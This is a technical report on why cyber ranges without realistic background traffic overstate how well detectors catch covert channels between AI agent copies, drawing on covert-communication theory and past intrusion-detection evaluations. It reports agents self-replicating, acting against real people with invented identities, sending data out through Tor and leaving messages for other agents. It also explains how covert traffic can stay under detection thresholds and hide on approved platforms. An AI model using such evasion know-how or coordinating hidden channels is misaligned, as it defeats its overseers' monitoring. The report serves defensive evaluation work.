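# Missing background traffic in cyber ranges and the overstated detection of covert AI agent channels

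## Cyber ranges, ordinary traffic and what it means to detect a hidden channel

A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual machines built for security tests and training. The 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes ranges as controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems. Operators can model a range on an office, a factory or a bank, let an attacker in, record everything and quickly rebuild it. Armed forces, governments and companies use ranges to test defensive tools and train the people who run them. More recently, researchers have put AI agents into ranges to see how far they get when the task is to break into a network. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out, until the task is finished.

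Isolation matters most for replicating agents, which install working copies of themselves on further machines. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed language models doing this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, and a successful copy could make the next one without help. Nobody should run that experiment among real users. When AISI left internet access on in one evaluation so that agents could download tools, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges. Range builders therefore have a safety reason to isolate their networks, but doing so removes most of the traffic that a real network carries.

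### Command channels, and agents that talk to each other

An attacker who has taken over a machine usually needs to send it instructions and get results back. The link that carries them is the command channel, often called command and control, or C2. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that attackers commonly try to make this link resemble normal traffic.

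In the textbook case, an intruder runs one server and every compromised machine reports to it. Ten machines make ten links, all to that server, and a defender who identifies it can look up which machines have contacted it. Ten agent copies that coordinate among themselves can form up to 45 pairs, with no common endpoint. They also need not be active at the same time, since one copy can leave a message for another to pick up later. Something close to this happened in the AISI evaluation. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Each copy can also plan for itself between messages, so a group of agents may need far less instruction than conventional malware.

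Replication also moves much more data than coordination. The smaller of the two open models that Air and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, copying it to a new machine moves about 54 gigabytes, which is hard to overlook on most networks. A message from one copy to another may take only a few kilobytes, so a defender who is good at detecting the copying could still miss all the messages that the copies exchange afterwards.

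For AI agents, a covert channel is communication arranged so that an observer does not notice it is taking place. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term more narrowly, as an unauthorised channel within one system that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. That definition mostly excludes agents on separate machines, so the broader sense suits them better. It covers any hidden link between agents, whether or not the link is also a command channel.

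### What an office network carries in a day

Background traffic is the harmless network activity of users, programs and services that goes on whether or not there is an attack. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016), which describes range software from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, treats it as the by-product of everyday work such as sending mail, reading web pages and chatting with colleagues.

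Software generates much ordinary traffic without anyone's involvement. Operating systems and applications fetch updates and send their makers telemetry, which is data on their condition and use. File-synchronisation clients copy each saved document to a cloud store and then to everyone who shares the folder. On developers' machines, build tools download packages of ready-made code, sometimes hundreds for one project. Much of this is platform traffic, meaning traffic to shared services such as cloud storage, code and package repositories, chat tools and AI model interfaces. MITRE points out that machines on a network are likely to be communicating with popular web services before an intruder arrives, which gives an intruder who uses the same services significant cover.

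Most ordinary traffic is encrypted. *DPMon* (2025) presents a tool for querying traffic logs without exposing individuals. It includes a week of campus traffic from May 2023, most of which was encrypted web sessions to popular sites, portals and social networks. The sensor at the campus border recorded how much data each connection carried, the round-trip time of its packets and, where the connection's opening message gave it, the server's name. A detector on such a network has to work from records like these, without the text of any message.

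*Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022) draws on the Czech national research network, which connects 500 institutions and about half a million users. Its dataset holds 140 million flow records, each a short summary of one connection, from two weeks in October 2021, or ten million a day. The mix of traffic keeps changing. *DataZoo* (2023), a toolset for working with three datasets from the same operator, lists the causes: devices come and go, traffic differs between busy and quiet hours, updates change the traffic a service produces, and new services appear without notice. The datasets label between 102 and 191 services, and a classifier trained on last month's traffic tends to perform worse on this month's.

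Calls to AI models are a recent addition to ordinary traffic, and they make covert agents harder to find. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured several open models and found that a prompt and its answer together averaged 7,593 bytes, about as much as an email or a visit to a web page, so size does not distinguish them. Their timing and direction are more distinctive. In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with three providers and found burst patterns unlike those of file downloads or video. Aggregate reports put this traffic at 74% download and 26% upload, but the download share actually ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the task and the stage of the exchange. They also recorded a coding agent that sent 24 prompts in 900 seconds, about one every 38 seconds, after a single human request.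 A machine that sent short encrypted messages to a remote service this often with nobody at the keyboard would once have interested a security analyst, but this is now normal in an office with software developers.

### What a closed range leaves out

A range can include whatever its builders install, such as logins to a central directory, an internal mail server, shared drives and a few intranet pages. It usually lacks traffic to and from the internet, and therefore nearly all platform traffic. The missing traffic includes real browsing, cloud mail, file synchronisation, telemetry, most updates and package downloads, and calls to commercial AI models.

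Cyber ranges normally have no link to outside networks, Braje explains, so their operators must generate all network activity from scratch. They can copy web pages but not a service such as Gmail, because Google will not hand over its software, so Lincoln Laboratory used an open-source mail program instead. Braje concedes that the resulting traffic does not exactly match real traffic, but says the users' actions are close enough for most exercises. That may well not be enough for a detector that works from packet sizes and timing.

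A less obvious problem is that a range has only the accounts somebody created for the exercise. An office has hundreds of people with years of mail, shared folders, group chats and half-finished projects, and much platform traffic comes from their working relationships. A file-synchronisation service with three users and no shared folders generates very little traffic.

Cost is another reason ranges lack background traffic. Braje calls ranges scarce and expensive, and the most faithful simulated users each need their own operating system, which limits how many fit on the hardware. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise describes the traditional method, in which experts script the network, services and attacks, as slow and costly. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that the people able to build a convincing corporate network are mostly busy defending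 real ones. A team short of money and engineers will spend both on the machines the agent is supposed to attack and postpone the background users. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, an introductory leaflet, says ranges include replicas of web pages, browsers and email "as needed by the customer".

### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors score each item they examine and raise an alert when the score passes a set value, the alert threshold. A convenient item is one machine's traffic over one hour, which is called a benign window if none of it is hostile.

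An invented office with 500 machines yields 12,000 such windows a day. Agents use a covert channel in 20 of them, and the other 11,980 are benign. The table gives one detector's results at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel windows flagged (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Benign windows flagged (of 11,980) | 120 | 12 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 0.1% |
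| Precision | 12% | 45% |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real covert channels that the detector flags. Counted by window, as it is here, the rate is 16 of 20 at the lower threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign windows that the detector wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 16 of 136 at the lower threshold. A false-positive rate of 1% here means 120 false alarms a day, so about seven in eight alerts are false. Raising the threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but also loses six of the 16 correct detections. A detection rate therefore means little without knowing the threshold and the harmless traffic used to choose it.

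### The claim, stated exactly

This report examines whether a detection rate measured against thin background traffic overstates the rate a detector would achieve on a working network while keeping false alarms to a tolerable number.

Let $k$ be the number of false alarms a day that the analysts can handle and $N$ the number of benign windows a day on the working network. The highest false-positive rate they can accept is then $\alpha = k/N$. In the invented office, with $k = 12$, it is 0.1%. Let $t_{\text{range}}$ be the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$ on the range's harmless traffic, and $t_{\text{work}}$ the lowest that does so on the working network's. Write $D(t)$ for the detection rate at threshold $t$. The claim is that

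$$D(t_{\text{range}}) > D(t_{\text{work}}).$$

The error is the difference between the two sides of the inequality. If the channel scores the same in both places, the inequality holds whenever harmless traffic on the working network requires a higher threshold and some of the channel's windows score between the two thresholds. In the office example, suppose that no harmless window on the range scores above 0.5. The range team sets its threshold there, sees no false alarms and reports a detection rate of 80%. The office has to raise the threshold to 0.9 to keep false alarms manageable for its analysts, and detects only 50%. The range team's report therefore overstates the office's detection rate by 30 percentage points, even though the detector and the channel are the same.

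Range traffic can lack volume or variety, and the two shortages cause different problems. Volume is the number of benign windows. A range of 20 machines produces 480 windows a day. If the detector flags none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence, treating the windows as independent), which would mean about 75 false alarms a day in the office. The usual remedies for this sampling problem are to run the range for longer and to multiply the measured rate by the size of the real network before calling it acceptable.

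Variety is the number of different things that harmless machines do, and running a cyber range for longer does not increase it. Ten scripted users who repeat the same routine for a month produce thousands of windows but hardly any new behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a small example from a related problem, finding unapproved AI agents on office computers. The agents were not hiding, and the evidence came more from the computer itself than from the network. Two of the detectors tested were simple rules that looked for a program that holds an encrypted connection to a remote service and also runs system commands. Three of the nine harmless workloads were what the paper calls behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to a service with no AI in it, such as a package index. Both rules flagged every twin. Without those three workloads,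 the test would have missed this failure, though the rules would have been just as bad. An early version of Canale and Soulis's own detector also flagged a harmless script, which had merely inherited a setting meant for AI tools. They found and fixed the fault because they had thought to include such a script. With nine workloads on one workstation, the study cannot show how common such cases are in a real office, but it does show that leaving out a single workload can hide a fault in a detector.

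Missing variety is therefore the more serious of the two, because it changes the false-positive rate and nobody can correct for it with arithmetic. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists, recommends simulated users who produce "benign anomalies that meaningfully interfere with detection and response". It also warns of simulation artefacts, which are accidental regularities in a test network that let a detector succeed for reasons absent from real networks. The crudest artefact is the absence of any users. *TempoNet* (Moore, Goel and colleagues, 2026) notes that defenders in such a range can find the attackers by noticing any traffic at all.

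A range could also understate what a detector can do. Moore and colleagues describe benign traffic as the baseline that detection systems and analysts use to tell normal from malicious, and a range without users has no such baseline. After six months of monitoring an accounts department, a detector may have established that the department's machines never contact a code repository, so a single visit will score high. On a week-old range every contact is new, and the same visit scores no higher than anything else. The channel's score then differs between the two networks, and $D$ is a different function on each. AISI's incident came to light when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network, which presumably stood out because little else at the institute used it. A baseline helps most where machines have regular traffic patterns and the channel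 departs from them. It helps much less on a developer's workstation, or where the agents use a platform that the whole office uses all day.

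## Theory: how ordinary traffic limits what a detector can find

Ordinary traffic makes a covert channel harder to find in two ways. Within one window, ordinary packets obscure the ones the channel adds. Across many windows, harmless machines produce more high scores, so the defender must raise the alert threshold to limit false alarms. Information theorists have solved the first problem exactly for a simple model of traffic. The second can be calculated using only the formula for precision and an assumption about how scores vary.

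### Extra packets in a Poisson stream

In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) consider a link on which one legitimate machine sends packets (the small units in which networks carry data) to another. A hidden sender may add its own packets, which a hidden receiver further along removes. An observer between the hidden sender and receiver tries to detect whether anyone is adding packets. The observer sees only when each packet passes and cannot read the packets or check who sent them. The model otherwise favors the observer, who knows the exact statistics of the legitimate traffic and the rate and method the hidden sender would use.

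Legitimate packets follow a Poisson process, so they arrive independently at a constant average rate $\lambda$. The number of packets in a period of length $T$ has mean $\lambda T$ and variance $\lambda T$. The observer has to choose between two hypotheses. Under $H_0$ the link carries only legitimate traffic. Under $H_1$ the hidden sender adds an independent Poisson stream of rate $\Delta$. The sum of independent Poisson streams is also Poisson, so the total looks exactly like legitimate traffic at the slightly higher rate $\lambda + \Delta$, and the only useful evidence is the number of packets.

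Let $P_{FA}$ be the probability of a false alarm and $P_{MD}$ the probability of a missed detection. Soltani and colleagues call the channel covert if every test the observer could use satisfies

$$P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

An observer who guesses at random scores exactly 1, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, watching the link hardly helps. Equivalently, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an observer who tolerates false alarms in 0.1% of periods will catch at most 10.1% of channels.

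The proof uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. If $D$ is the relative entropy between the packet counts under the two hypotheses, a standard inequality gives $P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1 - \sqrt{D/2}$ for any test. For two Poisson counts,

$$D = \Delta T - \lambda T \ln\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\lambda}\right) \le \frac{\Delta^2 T}{2\lambda},$$

because $\ln(1+x) \ge x - x^2/2$ for positive $x$. If the hidden sender keeps to $\Delta \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2\lambda/T}$, then $D$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ and the covertness condition holds with a little to spare. Multiplying that rate by $T$ gives the expected number of added packets:

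$$\Delta T = \varepsilon\sqrt{2\lambda T}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 1.4 covert packets among 100 background packets, and about 141 among a million. Increasing the background 10,000 times lets only 100 times as many covert packets go undetected, so the share of traffic that can be covert falls from 1.4% to 0.014%.

The converse limits the hidden sender however it times its packets. The observer counts packets for the whole period and raises an alert if the total exceeds $\lambda T + U$. By Chebyshev's inequality, setting $U = \sqrt{\lambda T/\alpha}$ keeps the false-alarm probability at or below $\alpha$. If the number of added packets grows faster than $\sqrt{\lambda T}$, it eventually far exceeds $U$, and the probability of a miss falls to zero. With a million background packets and $\alpha = 1\%$, $U$ is 10,000. *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani,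 Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives an earlier version of the theorem, whose bound on the probability of missing 20,000 added packets is then about 1%. Chebyshev's inequality is loose here because it holds for any distribution. With a normal approximation, about 4,700 added packets, less than half a percent of the traffic, are enough for the same two error rates.

A million packets is a modest amount of traffic. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) uses a recording from a working data centre in which one switch port carried about a million packets in just under six minutes, at an average of only 14 megabits a second. At up to 1,500 bytes each, 141 packets can carry around 200 kilobytes, enough for dozens of short messages between agents. Copying the 54-gigabyte model described earlier would take some 36 million packets, so the theorem supports the view that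 copying is much easier to detect than coordination.

The allowance also applies to the entire period of observation. At the same rate, the port would carry about 240 million packets in a day, of which the theorem allows about 2,200 to be covert. Sending 141 covert packets in each of the day's 240 six-minute periods would exceed this allowance, because the total would be about 34,000. An observer who keeps records and adds them up therefore becomes more likely to detect a channel that sends at a steady rate, provided that the background rate is constant and known.

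### Watching many links at once

Agent copies on several machines give the observer more to add up. Suppose that $m$ copies each use their own link, that all the links are equally busy and independent, and that one observer sees them all. If every copy adds packets at the same rate, the combined count contains all the useful evidence. Since Poisson streams add up, the background for that count is $m\lambda T$, and the theorem gives

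$$\text{total} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2m\lambda T}, \qquad \text{share of each copy} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda T}{m}}.$$

The total number of packets the copies can add grows as $\sqrt{m}$, so each copy's share shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. On 100 links with a million packets each, the copies together can add about 1,414 packets, or 14 each, whereas a copy on its own could add 141. If each of the 100 sent 141, the observer could reduce the sum of its two error probabilities to about 0.48, well below the 0.9 that covertness requires. A group of agents that exchanges many messages is therefore easier to detect than any one of its members, but only if the defender combines the evidence.

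In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker (2007) had found a similar pattern in steganography, the practice of hiding data inside innocent-looking files. The defender scores each picture in a large collection and combines the scores. Under most of the combining rules Ker analysed, the total amount of hidden data that escaped detection grew as the square root of the number of pictures. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* later tested the same relation within single images of different sizes, using three hiding methods and four detectors, and found close agreement.

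Ker's experiments also exposed a weakness in pooling. On some kinds of picture, the basic detector reported an average of 0.5% or more hidden content where there was none. This small bias hardly mattered for one picture, but over a large collection it caused many false alarms, because the combined detector couldn't distinguish a small bias in every picture from a small payload in every picture. Training the detector on pictures from the right source removed the problem.

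Network defenders face the same difficulty. The combined count on the 100 links above is 100 million packets, with a standard deviation of 10,000, or 0.01%. If the observer's estimate of the background rate is only 0.1% too low, the count will exceed the value the observer expects by ten standard deviations every time, even with no agents present. An observer could plausibly know the rate that precisely in a range where scripted users send traffic at fixed rates, but it is hard to see how anyone could in an office. Pooling is therefore one of the techniques whose performance a range is most likely to exaggerate.

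### Rare channels among many harmless windows

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 20 covert channels each occupy one window. The detector flags 19 of them. A range with 500 benign windows produces half a false alarm on average, so precision is 19/19.5, or about 97%. A working network with a million benign windows produces 1,000 false alarms, so precision is 19/1,019, or about 2%. With hourly windows, 21 machines produce about 500 windows in a day, and 500 machines produce about a million in twelve weeks.

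A defender who can handle only ten false alarms per million windows has to raise the threshold. How much this reduces detection depends on how the scores are distributed. We assume that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that channel scores follow a normal distribution with a higher mean $d$ and the same standard deviation.

1. A false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.090.
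2. A detection rate of 95% means that the average channel scores 1.645 above the threshold, so $d = 3.090 + 1.645 = 4.735$.
3. Ten false alarms per million is a rate of 0.001%, which puts the new threshold at 4.265.
4. The new detection rate is $\Phi(4.735 - 4.265) = \Phi(0.470) \approx 68\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| | 500 benign windows, threshold 3.090 | A million, threshold 3.090 | A million, threshold 4.265 |
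|---|---|---|---|
| Channels flagged (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 13.6 |
| False alarms | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Precision | 97% | 2% | 58% |

The range's operators could not have found the right threshold from its 500 windows. The lowest threshold that gives no false alarms in those windows is just above the highest benign score, which is typically about 3.0. A team that chose this threshold would report a detection rate of 96%, about 28 percentage points above what the network can achieve within its limit on false alarms. In this example, benign scores have the same distribution in the range and on the network, so the entire error comes from having too few windows in the range.

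Assuming normal scores probably overstates the detector's performance. Ker found that scores from image detectors had much heavier tails, close to a Student t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, in which extreme values are far more common. If the benign and channel scores in the example followed that distribution, the threshold would have to rise from about 22 to about 224, and the detector would miss almost every channel. Scores from network detectors may not have such heavy tails, but a defender who has not measured the tail cannot rely on the 68%.

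Tests of existing detectors show the same fall in precision. The general formula appears in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), which concerns attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. If a fraction $\pi$ of all windows contain an attack,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{detection rate} \times \pi}{\text{detection rate} \times \pi + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\pi)}.$$

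One neural network in that work classified 99.56% of test windows correctly, with a false-positive rate of 0.56%. The testbed handled 340 traffic flows a second. If the detector classified every flow at that false-positive rate and attacks were rare, it would raise almost two false alerts a second.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. One detector's precision fell from 89% to 7% when the number of harmless texts per injection rose from nine to 999. In a comparison of two detectors, the one that ranked texts better overall did worse when only false-positive rates below 10% were considered. Comparing detectors across all false-positive rates in a cyber range could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for a working network.

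In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector scored an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time. Yet when 2% of runs contained an attack, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. Three of the detectors also flagged harmless runs chosen to be difficult more often than ordinary harmless runs, and the mix of the two mattered as much to precision as the rarity of attacks. The calculation above holds that mix constant, so a range that leaves out the difficult cases will add a further error to the 28 points.

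Security researchers have known about the base-rate problem since at least 2000, but they still overlook it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious use of a computer's built-in commands. It produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they only later traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviewed detectors that do not rely on known signatures and found that most still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred. Rare exceptions reached one in a thousand, which is still 100 times the rate of one in 100,000 that the example here needs.

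The command detector's developers argue that it is better for analysts to sift through more alerts than to miss a real attack. That may be right when each alert takes seconds to check and a miss would be disastrous. But with 1,000 false alarms for 19 real channels, analysts have to pick out the real ones, and their error rate matters more than the software's. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, limiting comparisons to false-positive rates that people can handle, and stating how much work the false alarms would cause at the real number of harmless cases. It also warns that precision is misleading when a test contains too many attacks. In the example, channels occupy 3.8% of the windows in the range but 0.002% on the network.

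### How little 500 quiet windows can prove

The bound of about 0.6% given earlier, for a small range with no false alarms, comes from a short calculation. If the detector's true false-positive rate is $p$ and the windows are independent, the probability of a clean result in 500 benign windows is $(1-p)^{500}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.6\%.$$

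A false-alarm rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 false alarms in a million windows. The detector in the example, whose true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, would pass this test without a false alarm 61% of the time. A clean result therefore does not distinguish a detector that is good enough for the network from one that raises a hundred times too many false alarms.

For large numbers of windows, the bound is close to $3/n$. To show that the rate is below ten per million, the team would need about 300,000 benign windows without a false alarm, which a range of 20 machines would take more than twenty months to produce. The team could instead fit a curve to the scores it has and extrapolate to the tail. Ker did this after 10,000 simulations per case, since $S$ trials cannot directly measure a rate below $1/S$. The extrapolation is only as accurate as the assumed shape of the tail, and the difference between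 normal and t-distributed scores shows how much the result depends on that shape.

The windows are also probably not independent, because scripted users repeat themselves and one hour on a machine resembles the next. At the extreme, if all 24 windows from each machine were effectively copies, the 21 machines would provide only 21 independent observations, and the upper bound on the false-positive rate would rise from 0.6% to 13%.

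### Bursty traffic and uncertain observers

The insertion theorem assumes a steady Poisson background, which real links only partly resemble. Karagiannis, Molle and colleagues, in *A Nonstationary Poisson View of Internet Traffic*, tested the model on recordings from 2002 and 2003 of a backbone link carrying thousands of simultaneous connections. At scales below one second, the gaps between packets fitted the Poisson model very closely. Over several seconds and longer, the average rate drifted and the traffic showed long-range dependence, meaning that its level at one time was related to its level much later. Mixing many independent sources brings traffic closer to the Poisson model, and an office link mixes far fewer than a backbone. The gaps did not fit the model in two older recordings from slower networks, partly because programs that exchange requests and replies produced regular spikes.

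Soltani and colleagues extended their result to traffic whose gaps follow other distributions and again found that about $\sqrt{N}$ packets can go unnoticed among $N$. The proof still requires independent gaps, and it excludes some distributions, including the heavy-tailed Pareto. It therefore covers some departures from the Poisson model but not a drifting rate, the departure that makes the largest difference.

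For a roughly normal count with standard deviation $\sigma$, the allowance becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ replaces the Poisson value $\sqrt{\lambda T}$. If the background rate varies unpredictably by about 1% from one period to the next, $\sigma$ for a million packets is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the allowance rises from 141 packets to about 1,400. For 100 million packets, it rises from 1,400 to about 141,000. The covert share of the traffic no longer shrinks as the background grows, so a longer record of a busy link does not help a counting detector. Soltani and colleagues expected this linear growth for Poisson traffic with a variable rate but left the proof to future work.

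Similar results exist for radio, where background noise corresponds to background traffic. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) explain in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* that an observer's ignorance of the noise level does not help the hidden sender for long, because the observer can measure the noise during quiet periods. They then added a jammer that changes its power at random, so earlier measurements no longer reveal the present noise level. With the jammer, the amount of hidden data can grow in proportion to time even if the observer uses the best possible detector. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists both an observer's uncertainty about the background and a friendly jammer among the conditions that can defeat the square-root law.

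Researchers disagree about how general the square-root law is. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it with some scepticism, since other reasonable models of hidden communication allow capacity to grow linearly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* notes that linear growth requires perfect imitation of the background, which is unlikely for anything as complex as digital media because neither side knows the background perfectly. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, studied a detector with imperfect knowledge and still found a parallel to the law. Whether the law holds seems to depend largely on whether the detector can remove its uncertainty by observing more, which may not be possible if the background keeps changing.

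A closed range with scripted users is close to ideal for the observer. Its operators can record the background traffic before they release any agents, and the same scripts will run at the same rates during the test. Office traffic varies with Monday mornings, software updates and month-end accounts, so last week's traffic is an imperfect guide to today's. Besides understating the background traffic, the range therefore overstates how well a defender can know it.

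### Destinations, identities and content

The theorem also leaves out much of what defenders can see. Its observer knows only when packets pass, whereas a network sensor usually records where they are going. If the total traffic is a Poisson stream and each packet's destination is independent of the others, the packets to each destination form a smaller Poisson stream. Covert packets are then hidden only by other packets going to the same destination. If 10,000 of the million packets go to the agents' platform, the allowance falls from 141 to 14. If no harmless machine contacts that destination, the background rate is zero and a single packet is enough for detection.

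*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result for radio. The observer knows the protocols, timing and public signals in use, and subtracts everything predictable from them before looking for a hidden transmission. The square-root law still holds, but its constant depends on the remainder, which is the receiver's own noise plus the part of the public signal that the observer failed to subtract. The result assumes that this remainder is Gaussian with known variance, so it does not cover backgrounds that drift unpredictably.

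Total volume is a poor measure of whether a range has enough background traffic. A range team could generate a million packets of web browsing but none to the code repository the agents use to exchange messages. A detector that looks at destinations would then find the first message. In an office where developers use that repository all day, the same detector would either miss the channel or flag many of the developers too.

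How strongly traffic volume affects a detector depends on what the detector compares. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes detectors that match traffic against known attack signatures from those that model normal behaviour and flag deviations. Signature matching depends little on volume but misses new variants. Among the detectors that flag deviations, volume most affects those that count packets, bytes or connections across a whole link, and the square-root calculation applies to them directly. Models of a machine's overall behaviour also lose sensitivity as the machine becomes busier, particularly if its activity is irregular.

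Traffic volume hardly affects an allow-list, which permits contact only with approved destinations. It detects a forbidden connection as easily among a million packets as among a hundred. False alarms come from the variety of destinations, because staff and software keep contacting new ones for legitimate reasons. In a range with a dozen destinations, someone can list them all in an afternoon, and the list will never raise a false alarm. On any network, an allow-list cannot detect a channel that runs through an approved platform.

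Per-account baselines, which compare an account's activity with its own history, remain useful on approved platforms. Each baseline covers what one account normally does on one service, so the office can grow tenfold without adding traffic that hides that account's channel. However, more accounts require more comparisons, which produce more false alarms at the same threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per account per day, 500 accounts produce one false alarm every two days and 50,000 produce 50 a day.

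In the second scenario of their 2015 paper, Soltani and colleagues let the observer read packets and verify who sent them, so the hidden sender cannot add packets and can only alter the timing of genuine ones. Defenders seldom have that much access because most traffic is encrypted, although a company can inspect more on machines and accounts it manages. Verification also establishes only which account sent a message. If an agent acts through an employee's signed-in session, its messages pass the check, and the defender must again compare them with what that employee usually does.

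## Experiments: the same detectors on simulated and on real traffic

The calculations above depend on assumptions about how a detector's scores vary. A more direct test adds real traffic to the simulated background, keeps the detector, the attacks and the limit on false alarms the same, and counts detections again. Mahoney and Chan (2003) reported the clearest experiment of this kind in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They mixed traffic from a university server into the largest public benchmark of the time and reran five detectors. All five lost more than half of their detections, although one performed well in a different setting.

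The attacks were scans, break-ins and floods of traffic, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about covert channels. But the causes that Mahoney and Chan found could arise in any simulated network, and some of them also appeared in later studies of disguised traffic.

### The 1999 evaluation

Lincoln Laboratory created the benchmark for DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes an isolated network that represented a small air base and its internet connection. Scripted programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who browsed the web, exchanged mail and logged in to remote machines. About 411 megabytes a day passed between the base and a simulated internet. The team had matched the number of connections and their spread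 over the day to traffic from a real Air Force base in 1998. They also chose the words in mail and file transfers so that an existing Air Force detector would raise about as many false alarms as it did in service.

The team launched more than 200 instances of 58 attack types, mostly at four victim machines. Eight research groups tuned 18 detection systems on three weeks of traffic, then searched two more weeks for attacks whose times they did not know. Nearly all the systems reached their best detection rate at ten or fewer false alarms a day, which a single analyst could handle.

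Lippmann and colleagues attributed that figure to light traffic, a nearly fixed mix of traffic types and the three weeks of tuning, and warned that false-alarm rates from the test network might not hold at any working site. The simulation started browsing sessions according to a Poisson process whose rate varied with the time of day. Such traffic is close to the steady, well-understood background that favours the observer in the packet-insertion theorem.

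### A detector that should not have worked

Mahoney and Chan first wrote a detector that they thought could not work. It read one byte of the first packet in each incoming connection, recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred during a week without attacks, and then raised an alarm at any value that had not occurred before. The best version read the third byte of the sender's internet address. It found 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms in two weeks. The four best systems in the official evaluation had found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms.

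After the researchers mixed in real traffic, this version found no attacks and raised no false alarms, presumably because every value of that byte now occurred during training and none could look new. Another version read the "time to live", a counter that each router lowers by one as it forwards a packet. Its detections fell from 24 to five, and its false alarms rose from four to 43. A third version read half of the port number (the part of an address that identifies a service). It still found its four attacks, but its false alarms rose from zero to 1,664.

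Real traffic can therefore defeat a detector in two ways. First, harmless machines may already use the value that marked an attack, so the attack no longer scores high. This changes the function $D$ introduced earlier. Second, the attack may still score high, but many harmless packets now score just as high, so the defender has to raise the threshold. Mahoney and Chan describe detections lost in the first way as masked and those lost in the second as buried in false alarms. The theory section dealt mainly with the second.

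### Regularities in the simulated traffic

The real traffic came from the computer science department's main server at the Florida Institute of Technology. Mahoney and Chan made 50 recordings of two million packets each on weekdays in the autumn of 2002. They counted how many distinct values appeared in the fields that detectors read.

| Field in incoming traffic | Distinct values, simulated | Distinct values, real server |
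|---|---|---|
| Client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time to live | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender can accept) | 7 | 523 |
| Names of browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of secure-login software | 1 | 32 |

The real sample contained about four times as many incoming connections, which explains some of the difference. How the number of addresses grew is better evidence. Half of the simulated client addresses had appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic, so a detector had little left to learn after that. Running the simulation for another year would have added traffic but very few new addresses. On the real server, 53% of the addresses first appeared in the second half of the recordings.

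Real traffic also contained "crud", network engineers' term for malformed or pointless data sent by harmless software. Some web requests had misspelled headers, including "Connnection" with three n's. About 0.02% of real packets failed a basic error check, while none of the 12 million simulated packets from one week did. In the simulation, the only mail sessions that didn't open with the customary greeting belonged to two attacks. On the real server, 3% of mail sessions omitted it.

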